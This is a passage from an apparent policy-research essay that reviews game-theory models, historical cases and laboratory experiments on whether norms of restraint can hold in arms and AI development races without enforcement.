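Developers earn some income in each round of the race, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones skip them and move at a higher speed $s$. An unsafe developer runs a risk $r$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also be exposed in any round, in which case it loses that round's income.

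If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income. Suppose $s=1.5$ and $r=0.6$, and measure payoffs in units of the prize per round of safe development. Two safe developers then expect about 0.5 each, and two unsafe ones expect 0.3 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects 0.6 and leaves its rival with almost nothing. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, unsafe development earns 0.45 on average and safe development earns 0.25, so the unsafe strategy spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

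In general, the developers are collectively better off being safe when the risk $r$ is above $1-1/s$, where $s$ is the speed, but safe behaviour spreads without rules only when $r>1-1/(3s)$. At a speed of 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent, and the developers need rules when the risk is between them. Above 78 per cent the danger alone is enough to make them careful, and below 33 per cent rules would make them worse off. This last result counts only the developers' own average payoff, so it could change if a disaster also harmed people outside the race.

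In a long race, regular income matters more than the distant prize. At the same 60 per cent risk, safe developers now do better than unsafe ones. Being exposed is also a more serious penalty, because one round's income is no longer trivial compared with the prize. Han and colleagues find that, under some conditions, a regulator in a long race would do better to encourage risk-taking than to enforce precautions.

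They compare separate races of different lengths and don't follow a single race as it nears its end. Still, a norm could plausibly stop restraining the racers as the prize gets closer, even with the same inspectors and penalties, because $G$ grows in the inequality while $S$ stays constant.

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), reports that when the race is short, adding developers who retaliate in kind (Tit-for-Tat) does not make safe outcomes more common, because the unsafe developer wins the prize anyway. Penalties that slow the unsafe developer can work, even when they slow the punisher equally. If the penalty is large enough to stop the violator and the prize is very large, safe developers who punish prevail throughout the range where rules are needed. But both developers then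 stop making progress, and the same kind of penalty can suppress risk-taking that would have benefited everyone.

### Danger as a selfish reason to hold back

If the technology might destroy whoever builds it, the expected loss reduces the gain from cheating. Some researchers argue that this could make restraint rational for a purely selfish state.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for the United States racing China to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. A state that lost control of the system would face something stronger than any army, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. Katzke and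 Futerman conclude that both states should prefer that neither builds it, which makes the problem a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

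Their conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs, which they choose rather than estimate. They also give an example in which racing is rational even for a country that fully accepts the danger. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10 per cent. It builds the system anyway, because it thinks that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control.

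In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before selfish states pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and both states lose $C$ in a catastrophe. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest between equals, with fairly little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time. Racing is then worth $0.82\times(0.85-0.15C)$ and pausing is worth 0.5, so pausing is better once $C$ exceeds about 1.6. If the rival is racing, $C$ must exceed about 8.9 before a state will pause.

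| Contest between equals | $C$ needed to pause if the rival pauses | $C$ needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two limits, the contest is a stag hunt, where a norm can help simply by leading each state to expect restraint from the other. The problem is harder when the states are unequal. In a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, if the leader would win 90 per cent of the time when both paused, then for any $C$ between about 1.0 and 3.7 the leader pauses and the laggard races, because recklessness gives the laggard its best chance of winning.

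A "pause" in this model is not quite a ban, however. When both states pause, one of them still wins, only more slowly and without risk. This makes pausing look better than it would under a moratorium that might never end. Roussel and colleagues also treat the contest as a single choice, with no hidden programmes. They point to surveys, expert statements and summits since 2023 as signs that people see the danger as growing, but advancing AI may also make governments value victory more. (Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

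A long delay before the consequences also weakens the argument. At a discount factor of 0.9, an expected loss of 8 points in ten years reduces today's gain by only 2.8 points. The danger of a race can also undermine the threat of restarting it, which deters cheating. When Gan adds the scenario's risks to the game, including an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. No amount of monitoring helps until safety research has made a race more survivable, so cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back at high hazards even without a threat.

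### When inspection reveals too much

The models so far assume that better monitoring costs only money. But inspectors who check for a banned weapon may also learn where a country's other forces are and how weak they are. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

One model has a state that might secretly arm and another that might monitor it. An agreement between them requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

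An example with invented numbers shows how the first requirement changes as technology matures. A state loses 2 points on each secret attempt to arm and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 100, so it gains 8 on average. The agreement is worth 20 to the state. It loses that 20 if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. To deter cheating, the chance of losing the agreement must be at least 40 per cent, so the rival must be able to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If better technology raises the chance of success to 20 per cent, the rival must be able to detect at least seven-eighths of them.

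If inspections revealed nothing else, a state could always admit enough inspectors to meet the first requirement. Coe and Vaynman find that some agreement would then be possible however tempting it was to cheat. But the second requirement can rule out every level of inspection. It is hardest to meet when the weapon is small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, or when the sites to be inspected hold other military secrets. For example, inspectors could check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs at a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into bombs might mean searching many military bases.

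Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so more openness might not have ended the dispute permanently.

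Rivals that would both gain from restraint cannot reach a verified agreement when cheating is tempting, outside intelligence is too weak to detect it, and inspections strong enough to detect it would reveal too much. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that might arm has no internal cost to hold it back, so the result is arming or conflict. If the state does have an internal cost, a norm may still work. Suppose outside intelligence gives only a 20 per cent chance of discovery and the sanction takes ten years to arrive. With the values used at the start of this section, the sanction is worth 2.8, and the internal cost must make up the other 7.2. Governments can still sign a treaty without inspections, as they did for biological weapons, but signing doesn't by itself improve detection.

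Whether advanced AI falls into this category is disputed. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make inspection easier. Their expectation is doubtful if the same data centres serve ordinary customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to limit the valuable civilian ones. Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the loss of secrets. If each country minded that loss as much as the expense, the effective price of monitoring would double, and no agreement could begin in Gan's example.

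Restraint may not always have to depend this heavily on a norm, because detection from outside can improve. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with two rounds of Cold War talks. The first round, over a proposed freeze on nuclear arms, failed. The second produced the SALT I agreement without inspections, after the two sides had become more confident that they could monitor each other on their own.

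## Theories of how norms come to be obeyed without enforcement

A state's own slight reluctance to break a norm can replace a great deal of monitoring, but the models so far assume this reluctance without explaining it. The best-known explanation is Finnemore and Sikkink's "life cycle". Campaigners persuade a few states to adopt a norm, those states press the others to follow, and eventually people stop arguing about it.

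| Stage | Who acts | Why | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners ("norm entrepreneurs") and their organisations | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international bodies, networks of campaigners | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Imitation, praise and pressure |
| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | People take the norm for granted | Training, repetition and habit |

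Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was a typical norm entrepreneur. After witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could protect the wounded and still win.

The cascade begins at a tipping point. Between the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848 and 1930, 20 states, about a third of those then in existence, gave women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, including some with no campaign at home. Support for a ban on land mines reached 60 states, again about a third, in May 1997. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 states had accepted the treaty by the end of that year. They tentatively suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm. They also say that nobody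 has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it.

In a technology race, which states adopt a norm may matter more than how many do. If only three states can build a weapon, a ban signed by the other 190 does not stop the race. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, and both backed the ban in mid-1997.

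Imitation can also work against restraint. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument by Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman that developing states may buy advanced weapons for status rather than for use in war. The same desire for esteem that leads states to adopt a ban could also lead them to acquire a weapon they see as the mark of a modern army.

Campaigners have a harder time establishing a norm when a technology's consequences take a long time to appear. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. Norms against smoking, for example, may have gained strength once people learned what second-hand smoke did to bystanders. Campaigners against land mines could show photographs of the injured, but no such photographs exist for a technology that has not yet hurt anyone. Campaigners can instead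 try to attach the new norm to an old one, as happened when people linked gas weapons to the long-standing ban on poison.

### How a state can internalise a norm

*The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* quotes the sociologist John Finley Scott's remark that internalisation is a metaphor, in which something moves from outside the mind to inside it. A state has no mind, so a norm it internalises has to end up in its laws, routines and the people who work for it.

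In the 1990s Harold Koh, an American international lawyer, used the term "transnational legal process" for the legal route by which states come to obey norms. Governments, campaigners and others meet in a forum, such as a court or treaty conference, which interprets an international rule. Legislatures, courts and ministries then build that interpretation into domestic law and procedure. A government that later wants to break the international rule must also break or repeal its own law, and its own lawyers may object.

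Armed forces can also absorb a norm through their routines. If the military manual forbids a weapon, instructors don't teach it, exercises don't include it, no officer builds a career on it and nobody has a budget for storing it. A minister who wants the weapon has to create the training, career paths and budget from nothing, probably by taking resources from another branch. But once a weapon has its own budget and officers, those officers will resist a ban, so a norm is much easier to establish before the first large purchase.

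Professional training also affects which norms officials accept. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Peter Haas's study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. At the World Bank, by contrast, many economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not justify such projects as "good economics". Whether a defence ministry absorbs a norm may therefore depend on whether its advisers are lawyers, doctors or weapons engineers.

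The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel distinguishes officials who learn to play the role expected of them from officials who come to believe that the norm is right. Both may comply without calculating what they would gain, but those who believe in the norm are more likely to keep following it after moving to a different ministry. National identity can lead to either kind of compliance, as when officials avoid a weapon because "we are not that sort of country", whether or not they have thought about why.

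Koh's and Checkel's accounts both depend on contact with outsiders, which secret weapons programmes are designed to prevent. The people most able to break the norm may therefore have had the least exposure to it.

Internalising a norm can make staff more likely to expose a breach, as well as feel worse about committing one. Suppose a secret programme needs 200 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of objecting strongly enough to expose it. The chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. If each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, it falls to 18 per cent. This assumes that managers don't screen their recruits, though, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its size.

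### Axelrod's norms game

People who believe in a norm may still not bother to enforce it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published a computer simulation of this problem in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

In Axelrod's norms game, each of 20 players gets a chance to break a norm. A player who breaks it gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. The program randomly draws a probability between 0 and 1 that any given other player will see the breach, and the player knows this probability when deciding. Each player has two traits. Boldness is the highest probability of being seen at which the player will still break the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that the player punishes a breach it sees. When a player punishes a violator, the punisher loses 2 points and the violator loses 9.

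In Axelrod's simulation, players who score at least one standard deviation above the average after four rounds leave two copies of themselves, those at least one below leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change a trait. Punishing lowers the punisher's own score but deters breaches for everyone's benefit, so punishers tend to score worse than players who ignore breaches. Vengefulness falls, boldness rises and the norm collapses. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm usually collapses. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 much longer runs.

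Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players may also punish anyone who sees a breach and fails to punish it. The punisher again loses 2 points and the target loses 9, and a player's vengefulness applies to both kinds of punishment. The norm now survived in all five of his runs.

Galan and Izquierdo ran this version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. They trace this partly to breaches that are hard to see. A witness who doesn't punish a violator saves 2 points but risks being punished by each of 18 other players, losing 9 points each time. If all of them are fully vengeful and each has a chance $S$ of noticing, the expected loss is $162S$, so the witness does better by not punishing when $S$ is below about 1.2 per cent. Once players are so cautious that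 they break the norm only when the chance of being seen is this low, forgiving players do better than vengeful ones. As vengefulness falls, witnesses can also safely ignore breaches that are easier to see. States that cheat on an arms treaty also have good reason to choose breaches that few others will notice.

Enforcement can decay even when nobody breaks the norm, though theories of norm decline more often start from open challenges. Without breaches, vengeful and forgiving players score the same, so the mix of the two drifts at random, and too few punishers may be left when a breach occurs. Raising the reward for a breach from 3 points to 10 made the norm hold in almost all simulation runs, because more breaches took place in view of others and players who failed to punish them were caught more often.

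The norm's survival also depends heavily on the size of the penalties. In a single round, a player can gain at most 3 points by breaking the norm but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the points that both punisher and punished lose in a metanorm punishment to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed when they chose which players to copy by comparing random pairs, a change that should not matter if the original result is robust.

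They acknowledge that the long-run behaviour of a fixed model may be irrelevant to a changing world, and nobody knows how many years a generation in the model represents. Axelrod's result may therefore still hold for a limited period. But even when the metanorm works, it does so by keeping everyone under threat, so nobody comes to obey without enforcement.

### How internalisation could spread

Guilt seems to put its owner at a disadvantage against rivals who feel none, so one might expect competition to eliminate it. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, used simulations to find out when it would survive. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, restate their assumption about what each individual tries to maximise. Without the later paper's additions,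 it is

$$u=(1-\eta)\pi+v\eta x.$$

Here $\pi$ is the material payoff, $x$ is 1 if the individual contributes to the group's work and 0 if not, and $v$ is the value of obeying the norm. The trait $\eta$ measures how far the individual has internalised the norm, from 0 (cares only about material payoffs) to 1 (cares only about the norm).

Lozano and colleagues use the earlier model's procedure, in which individuals who accumulate more material payoff have more offspring within their group, and groups that contribute more leave more descendant groups. Satisfaction from obeying the norm doesn't itself help anyone reproduce, so free riders tend to gain within a group. Groups with many contributors, however, tend to outgrow the rest. Punishment reduces the free riders' advantage, and people who have internalised the norm avoid being punished without having to work out when they might get caught.

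Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolves under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promote the punishment of free riders. Promoting participation alone was not effective. Most individuals internalised norms to an intermediate degree, though some simulations also produced a few who would sacrifice anything for the group and a few whom norms did not affect at all.

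Even partial internalisation greatly reduces the enforcement needed. Suppose contributing costs an individual 1 point more than it returns, and $v$ is also 1.

| Internalisation ($\eta$) | Expected penalty needed for compliance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 or more | None |

A delayed penalty would have to be larger, but guilt doesn't wait for an inspector's report.

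In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, every free rider can be punished. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) models a world in which half of all actions go unobserved. Individuals caught free riding lose their share of the group's benefits, and everyone knows in advance how likely they are to be seen. If that share is worth twice what they give up by contributing, purely self-interested individuals contribute only when the chance of being seen is at least 50 per cent. Those who can internalise the norm gradually learn to contribute whatever the chance of being seen, as long as most of their group contributes. If most of the group stops, they gradually return to weighing their own gain.

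Odouard and colleagues started some simulations with 2 per cent internalisers and others with 2 per cent unconditional cooperators. For a middle range of benefits, roughly 3 to 3.5 times what contributors gave up, internalisers at least doubled cooperation in most cases, excluding accidental cooperation. Outside that range, they made no significant difference. Their effect was strongest when they made up about 10 per cent of the population. Most of the increase came from other people, who had more to lose from exclusion when their group was producing more.

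This suggests that a minority with a conscience can be enough to sustain a norm, but that their conscience depends on what others appear to be doing. Officials who restrain themselves because "everyone does" may stop once they learn of a rival's secret programme, even if they would otherwise have passed up a chance to cheat in secret.

States don't reproduce, and few of them die out, so this sort of selection probably explains little about states and more about the people who work for them. Gintis (2004) adds that a costly norm can "hitchhike" on a general tendency to internalise norms that usually benefit the individual. An official with no particular view of a weapon may obey a ban on it because obeying official rules has generally served them well.

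Learning can also change people much faster than selection does. *Modelling social norms* sets out a model by Gavrilets in which people feel discomfort when they act against their own view of what is right. The discomfort grows with the square of the gap between action and view, and the person's view then moves towards what they did. If each breach closes 20 per cent of the gap, an official who at first fully believes in restraint will feel only about a quarter as much discomfort at the fourth breach as at the first. The process also works in reverse, so an official who at first complies only because of inspectors may come to believe in restraint.

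Both kinds of model therefore suggest that enforcing a norm early can help it to be obeyed later without enforcement. *The right thing to do* (2017) reports Gavrilets's view that such models can help explain why institutions borrowed from other countries often fail. States that join a treaty during a cascade may face a similar problem, because they can copy its text without going through the years of enforcement that made compliance a habit elsewhere.

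### Long calm and sudden change

A norm can also last without punishment or conscience. The economist Peyton Young explains conventions as behaviour that is each person's best choice as long as enough others follow it. People respond to what they have seen others do recently, and occasionally they experiment or make mistakes. A few deviations don't change other people's best choice, so the convention can last for a very long time. But if enough deviations happen to coincide, that choice changes and the group quickly moves to a new convention.

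The earlier stag hunt shows how abrupt this can be. Suppose each of ten governments chooses the best response to how many of them held back last year, but departs from it one year in ten. With the original payoffs, holding back is best if at least a third of them did so, and seven must depart in the same year to switch the whole group to racing. That happens about once in 110,000 years. If the technology matures and the payoff for racing against a rival that holds back rises from 3 to 4.5, holding back is best only if at least two-thirds do so. Four departures in the same year are then enough, and that happens about once in 78 years.

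Until the tipping year, about nine governments in ten hold back, just as they did before the payoff rose, so someone tracking compliance would see no warning. The year after four governments race, nearly all governments do. If there are only four governments, two racing is enough to tip the others, and the average wait until the tipping year is about 19 years.

Hidden breaches could make the change even more sudden. Governments can respond only to breaches they know about, so several secret programmes might have no effect on other governments for years, then lead the whole group to abandon the norm when a defector reveals them all at once.

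Young's explanation covers fewer cases than Axelrod's. Mintz-Woo (2010) points out in *R. Axelrod* that Young requires a norm to be a best response, whereas Axelrod does not. Young's account can therefore explain restraint in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Do norms only record what the powerful want?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and interest, argue more simply that powerful states condemn weapons they don't need, and weaker states go along because they have little choice. The ban then needs no enforcement because no powerful state wants to break it. The land-mine treaty fits this quite well, since the United States stayed out of it while claiming to need the mines in Korea.

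Lozano and colleagues' simulations show how power can produce cooperation that looks like obedience to a norm. Individuals fight over what the group produces, and winners rise in rank and become more likely to win again. When there is no limit on rank, about half the population contributes, mostly low-ranked individuals who need the income, while those above them take much of what they produce. Hardly anyone internalises the norm. When the gaps in rank are limited, internalisation becomes substantial and many more people contribute.

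Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms often spread without the strongest states. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. The land-mine ban also spread without the United States. These cases count against the claim that powerful states write all the norms, but they don't show that a norm can keep a powerful state from doing something it badly wants to do. Suffrage is a particularly weak test, because giving women the vote doesn't make a country easier to attack.

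A deeper reply is that campaigners try to change what governments want, so a government that follows a norm out of self-interest may still have been changed by it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since any behaviour can then count as evidence of changed interests. Reading notes on Finnemore and Sikkink at adambrown.info similarly criticise as circular their claim that slavery depended on a belief that it was appropriate. The criticism is fair if the only evidence for the belief is slavery itself. It is less damaging to their wider method, which treats norms and behaviour separately.

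The best evidence against the realist account would be a powerful state that kept obeying a norm against a weapon after the weapon became useful to it. Interest may explain why the norm began, but the state's original lack of interest in the weapon couldn't explain why it still held back. The nuclear taboo is the example usually proposed, though deterrence might explain the same restraint.

### Signs of internalisation

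According to *How we learn social norms*, people follow a norm they have internalised even when those around them do not, and they tend to react emotionally when others break it. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, prefers to define norms by compliance, enforcement and commentary, which researchers can observe.

| Event | If officials are calculating | If they have internalised the norm |
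|---|---|---|
| Monitoring gets worse | Breaches become more common | Behaviour barely changes |
| The weapon becomes more useful | Private papers weigh up acquiring it | Nobody proposes it, or colleagues are shocked when someone does |
| A new leader wants the weapon | Staff draw up options | Staff object, delay or resign |
| An ally breaks the norm | They stay quiet if criticism is costly | They criticise the ally anyway |
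| A loophole appears | They use it | They avoid it or ask to have it closed |

None of this evidence is decisive alone. Staff may delay because they fear prosecution, and an official may criticise an ally to gain favour elsewhere. The absence of a proposal from the archives is also ambiguous, so a record of people rejecting one is more informative.

An official's motives are especially hard to judge from their response to a rival's breach. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow social norms only if they believe others do, which distinguishes these norms from moral ones. An official who abandons restraint after a rival's breach might have been calculating all along, or might have sincerely followed a norm that applied only while others kept it. The official's earlier behavior, when cheating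 was easy and the rival still seemed to be complying, would help distinguish these explanations.

Rivals, like researchers, have trouble telling whether a government's restraint is sincere, and they have more at stake. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that people find it hard to show others that their motives are sincere, and that such signals must require some sacrifice to be reliable. So even a government whose officials consider germ weapons unthinkable may have to open its laboratories before a suspicious rival believes it.

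## Laboratory experiments on delay, habit and norm change

Economists use games played by students for small sums of money to study how delay affects cheating, because they can change the delay while keeping everything else the same. They couldn't do this with a real treaty, since nobody can slow down its inspectors to see whether governments cheat more.

### How quickly players can answer each other

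Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each play more than 30 60-second prisoner's dilemma games, with a new anonymous partner each time. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Points built up at a rate of 10 for each player while both cooperated, and 4 or 8 while both defected. A player who exploited a cooperating partner earned 14 or 18, and the partner got nothing. Students earned about $17.50 on average.

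Some students saw their partner's moves immediately. Others played a game divided into eight steps and learned their partner's moves only at the end of each step. A third group learned them only when the game was over.

| When players saw their partner's choice | Median share of time both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 89% |
| Every 7.5 seconds | 25% |
| At the end | 0% |

When players could see each other's moves immediately, they usually responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting rarely earned even one cent more than cooperating. Most players who defected did so only in the last three seconds.

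Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from 2 to 60, using the payoffs of 18 and 4. Cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the steps got longer, and with steps of 15 seconds or more it never got going. They had predicted a median cooperation rate of

$$c = 1-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,x}{10-y}\,\tau,$$

where $x$ is the payoff for exploiting a partner, $y$ is the payoff when both defect, and $\tau$ is the reaction lag as a fraction of the game. The results were close to this. With payoffs of 18 and 4, the formula reaches zero at a lag of about 14 seconds. If mutual defection pays 8 instead of 4, it reaches zero at under 5 seconds, because players have less to lose from a breakdown. The earlier inequality for detection lags has the same property.

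This is good evidence that a slower response weakens cooperation, but the experiment's conditions favored cooperation more than those of a technology race would. Players learned of every defection within one step, and the defector gained no lasting lead. The steps also delayed both the news of a defection and the reply to it, so the results can't separate the effects of slow detection and slow response. It is also unclear what a quarter of a one-minute game corresponds to for two governments that expect to deal with each other indefinitely.

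### When the benefit comes late, or goes to someone else

When consequences are slow to arrive, people who hold back now may wait years for the benefit. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, varied this delay in a game about climate change. Each player in a group of six had €40 and could put some of it into a common pool. If the pool reached €120, half of the group's money, the group earned a further €45 per player. Some groups would receive this money the next day and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would help the climate decades later but pay the players nothing.

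In *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013), all 11 groups in the oak-tree version missed the target, and the closest reached €116. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect.

The oak-tree version changed who benefited as well as when. A player who cared only about money would have contributed nothing even if the trees had grown immediately, so this version can't show how much of the failure came from delay. Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2016) compared pollution that accumulates and keeps doing damage with pollution that does its damage immediately and disappears. Cooperation was no lower on average when the pollution lasted, although it seemed to decline once a lot of pollution had built up.

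Jochem Marotzke, one of Jacquet's co-authors, argued in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection will work only if the people making the effort also get a short-term material benefit. For a weapons ban, this might mean offering states trade or civilian technology as soon as they join.

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, studied restraint that benefits only other people. Five online players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

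When players decided individually, 68 per cent took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but this was not enough to sustain the pools. Only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group had refilled, and none was left by the fourth group. Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take and gave every member the median vote. Under this rule, all 20 pools survived until the game ended.

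Voting made such a difference partly because it let a restrained majority protect the pool. Suppose restrained players take 10 units and greedy ones take 20. Without a vote, one greedy player is enough to ruin the pool, and if 68 per cent of players are restrained, only about 15 per cent of groups will have no greedy member. With a vote, three restrained players are enough to save the pool, and 81 per cent of groups will have at least three. Voting also raised the restrained share to 88 per cent, perhaps because people no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. At that share, nearly 99 per cent of groups would have a restrained majority.

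The vote had to bind everyone to protect the pool. In another version, three players' vote bound only themselves, and the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' actual choices to simulate 15 groups in a row. Only 1.5 per cent of pools survived in this version, against 84 per cent when the vote bound all five players. Rival governments are closer to the version with two unbound players, since no vote binds a state that refuses to take part.

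### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know how much restraint is enough to prevent a disaster. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own.

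| What the students knew | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips needed, loss of €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips needed, loss of €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation did not suffer when students were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but it collapsed when they were unsure how many chips were needed to prevent it. With a known threshold, the game is a stag hunt. If the group needs 150 chips and the others have bought their 135, a student can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6 on the remaining 15. A threshold that could be anywhere from 100 to 200 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student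 who buys it. With the €0.05 that every chip pays, the student gains €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1, although the group as a whole gains €2.

Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges unreliable. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain but the loss was certain, 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged.

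In a later paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how far the uncertainty would have to shrink before cooperation recovered. Their model predicted that the range of possible thresholds could be no wider than about 16 chips. When it ran from 145 to 155, four groups in ten were certain to avoid disaster, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance. When it ran from 140 to 160, every group failed. (The paper's results for a fixed threshold and for the range from 100 to 200 match those of 2012, so they may come from the same groups.)

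The same difficulty affects technologies whose danger point is unknown. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be, or how far an experiment on a virus must go, before it could cause a catastrophe. One more step may add only slightly to the danger, and whoever takes it keeps most of the gain while everyone shares the risk. This problem doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing because its firms know where the safety threshold is. The 2014 results suggest that research to narrow the uncertainty may have no visible effect on behaviour for a long time and then a large effect. Barrett and Dannenberg don't expect climate scientists to narrow the uncertainty enough, and recommend enforcement such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

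The students in those experiments knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the odds either, although *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some studies found no significant difference. A vague warning still seems better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

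Manfred Milinski, Stefania Innocenti and colleagues tested whether small disasters lead people to prevent a large one, using a climate game described in the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*. Groups of six had ten rounds to reach a target, and some groups also faced costly climate events along the way, which they could avoid by contributing enough. Many of these groups suffered losses, but they reached the final target only as often as groups that faced no such events, according to *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. Early signs of harm may not be enough to produce restraint, even when the players themselves are harmed.

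### Whether cooperation becomes a habit

The closest laboratory analogue of internalisation is an experiment in which people first cooperate because it benefits them and then face a situation in which it doesn't. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) randomly assigned sessions at a Harvard laboratory to one of two environments, each consisting of repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

In the cooperative environment, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of leading to another with the same partner. A player who defected gained 1 point immediately but could expect to lose 21 points from future cooperation. In the other environment, the chance was only one in eight, and a defector gained 2 points and could expect to lose less than half a point.

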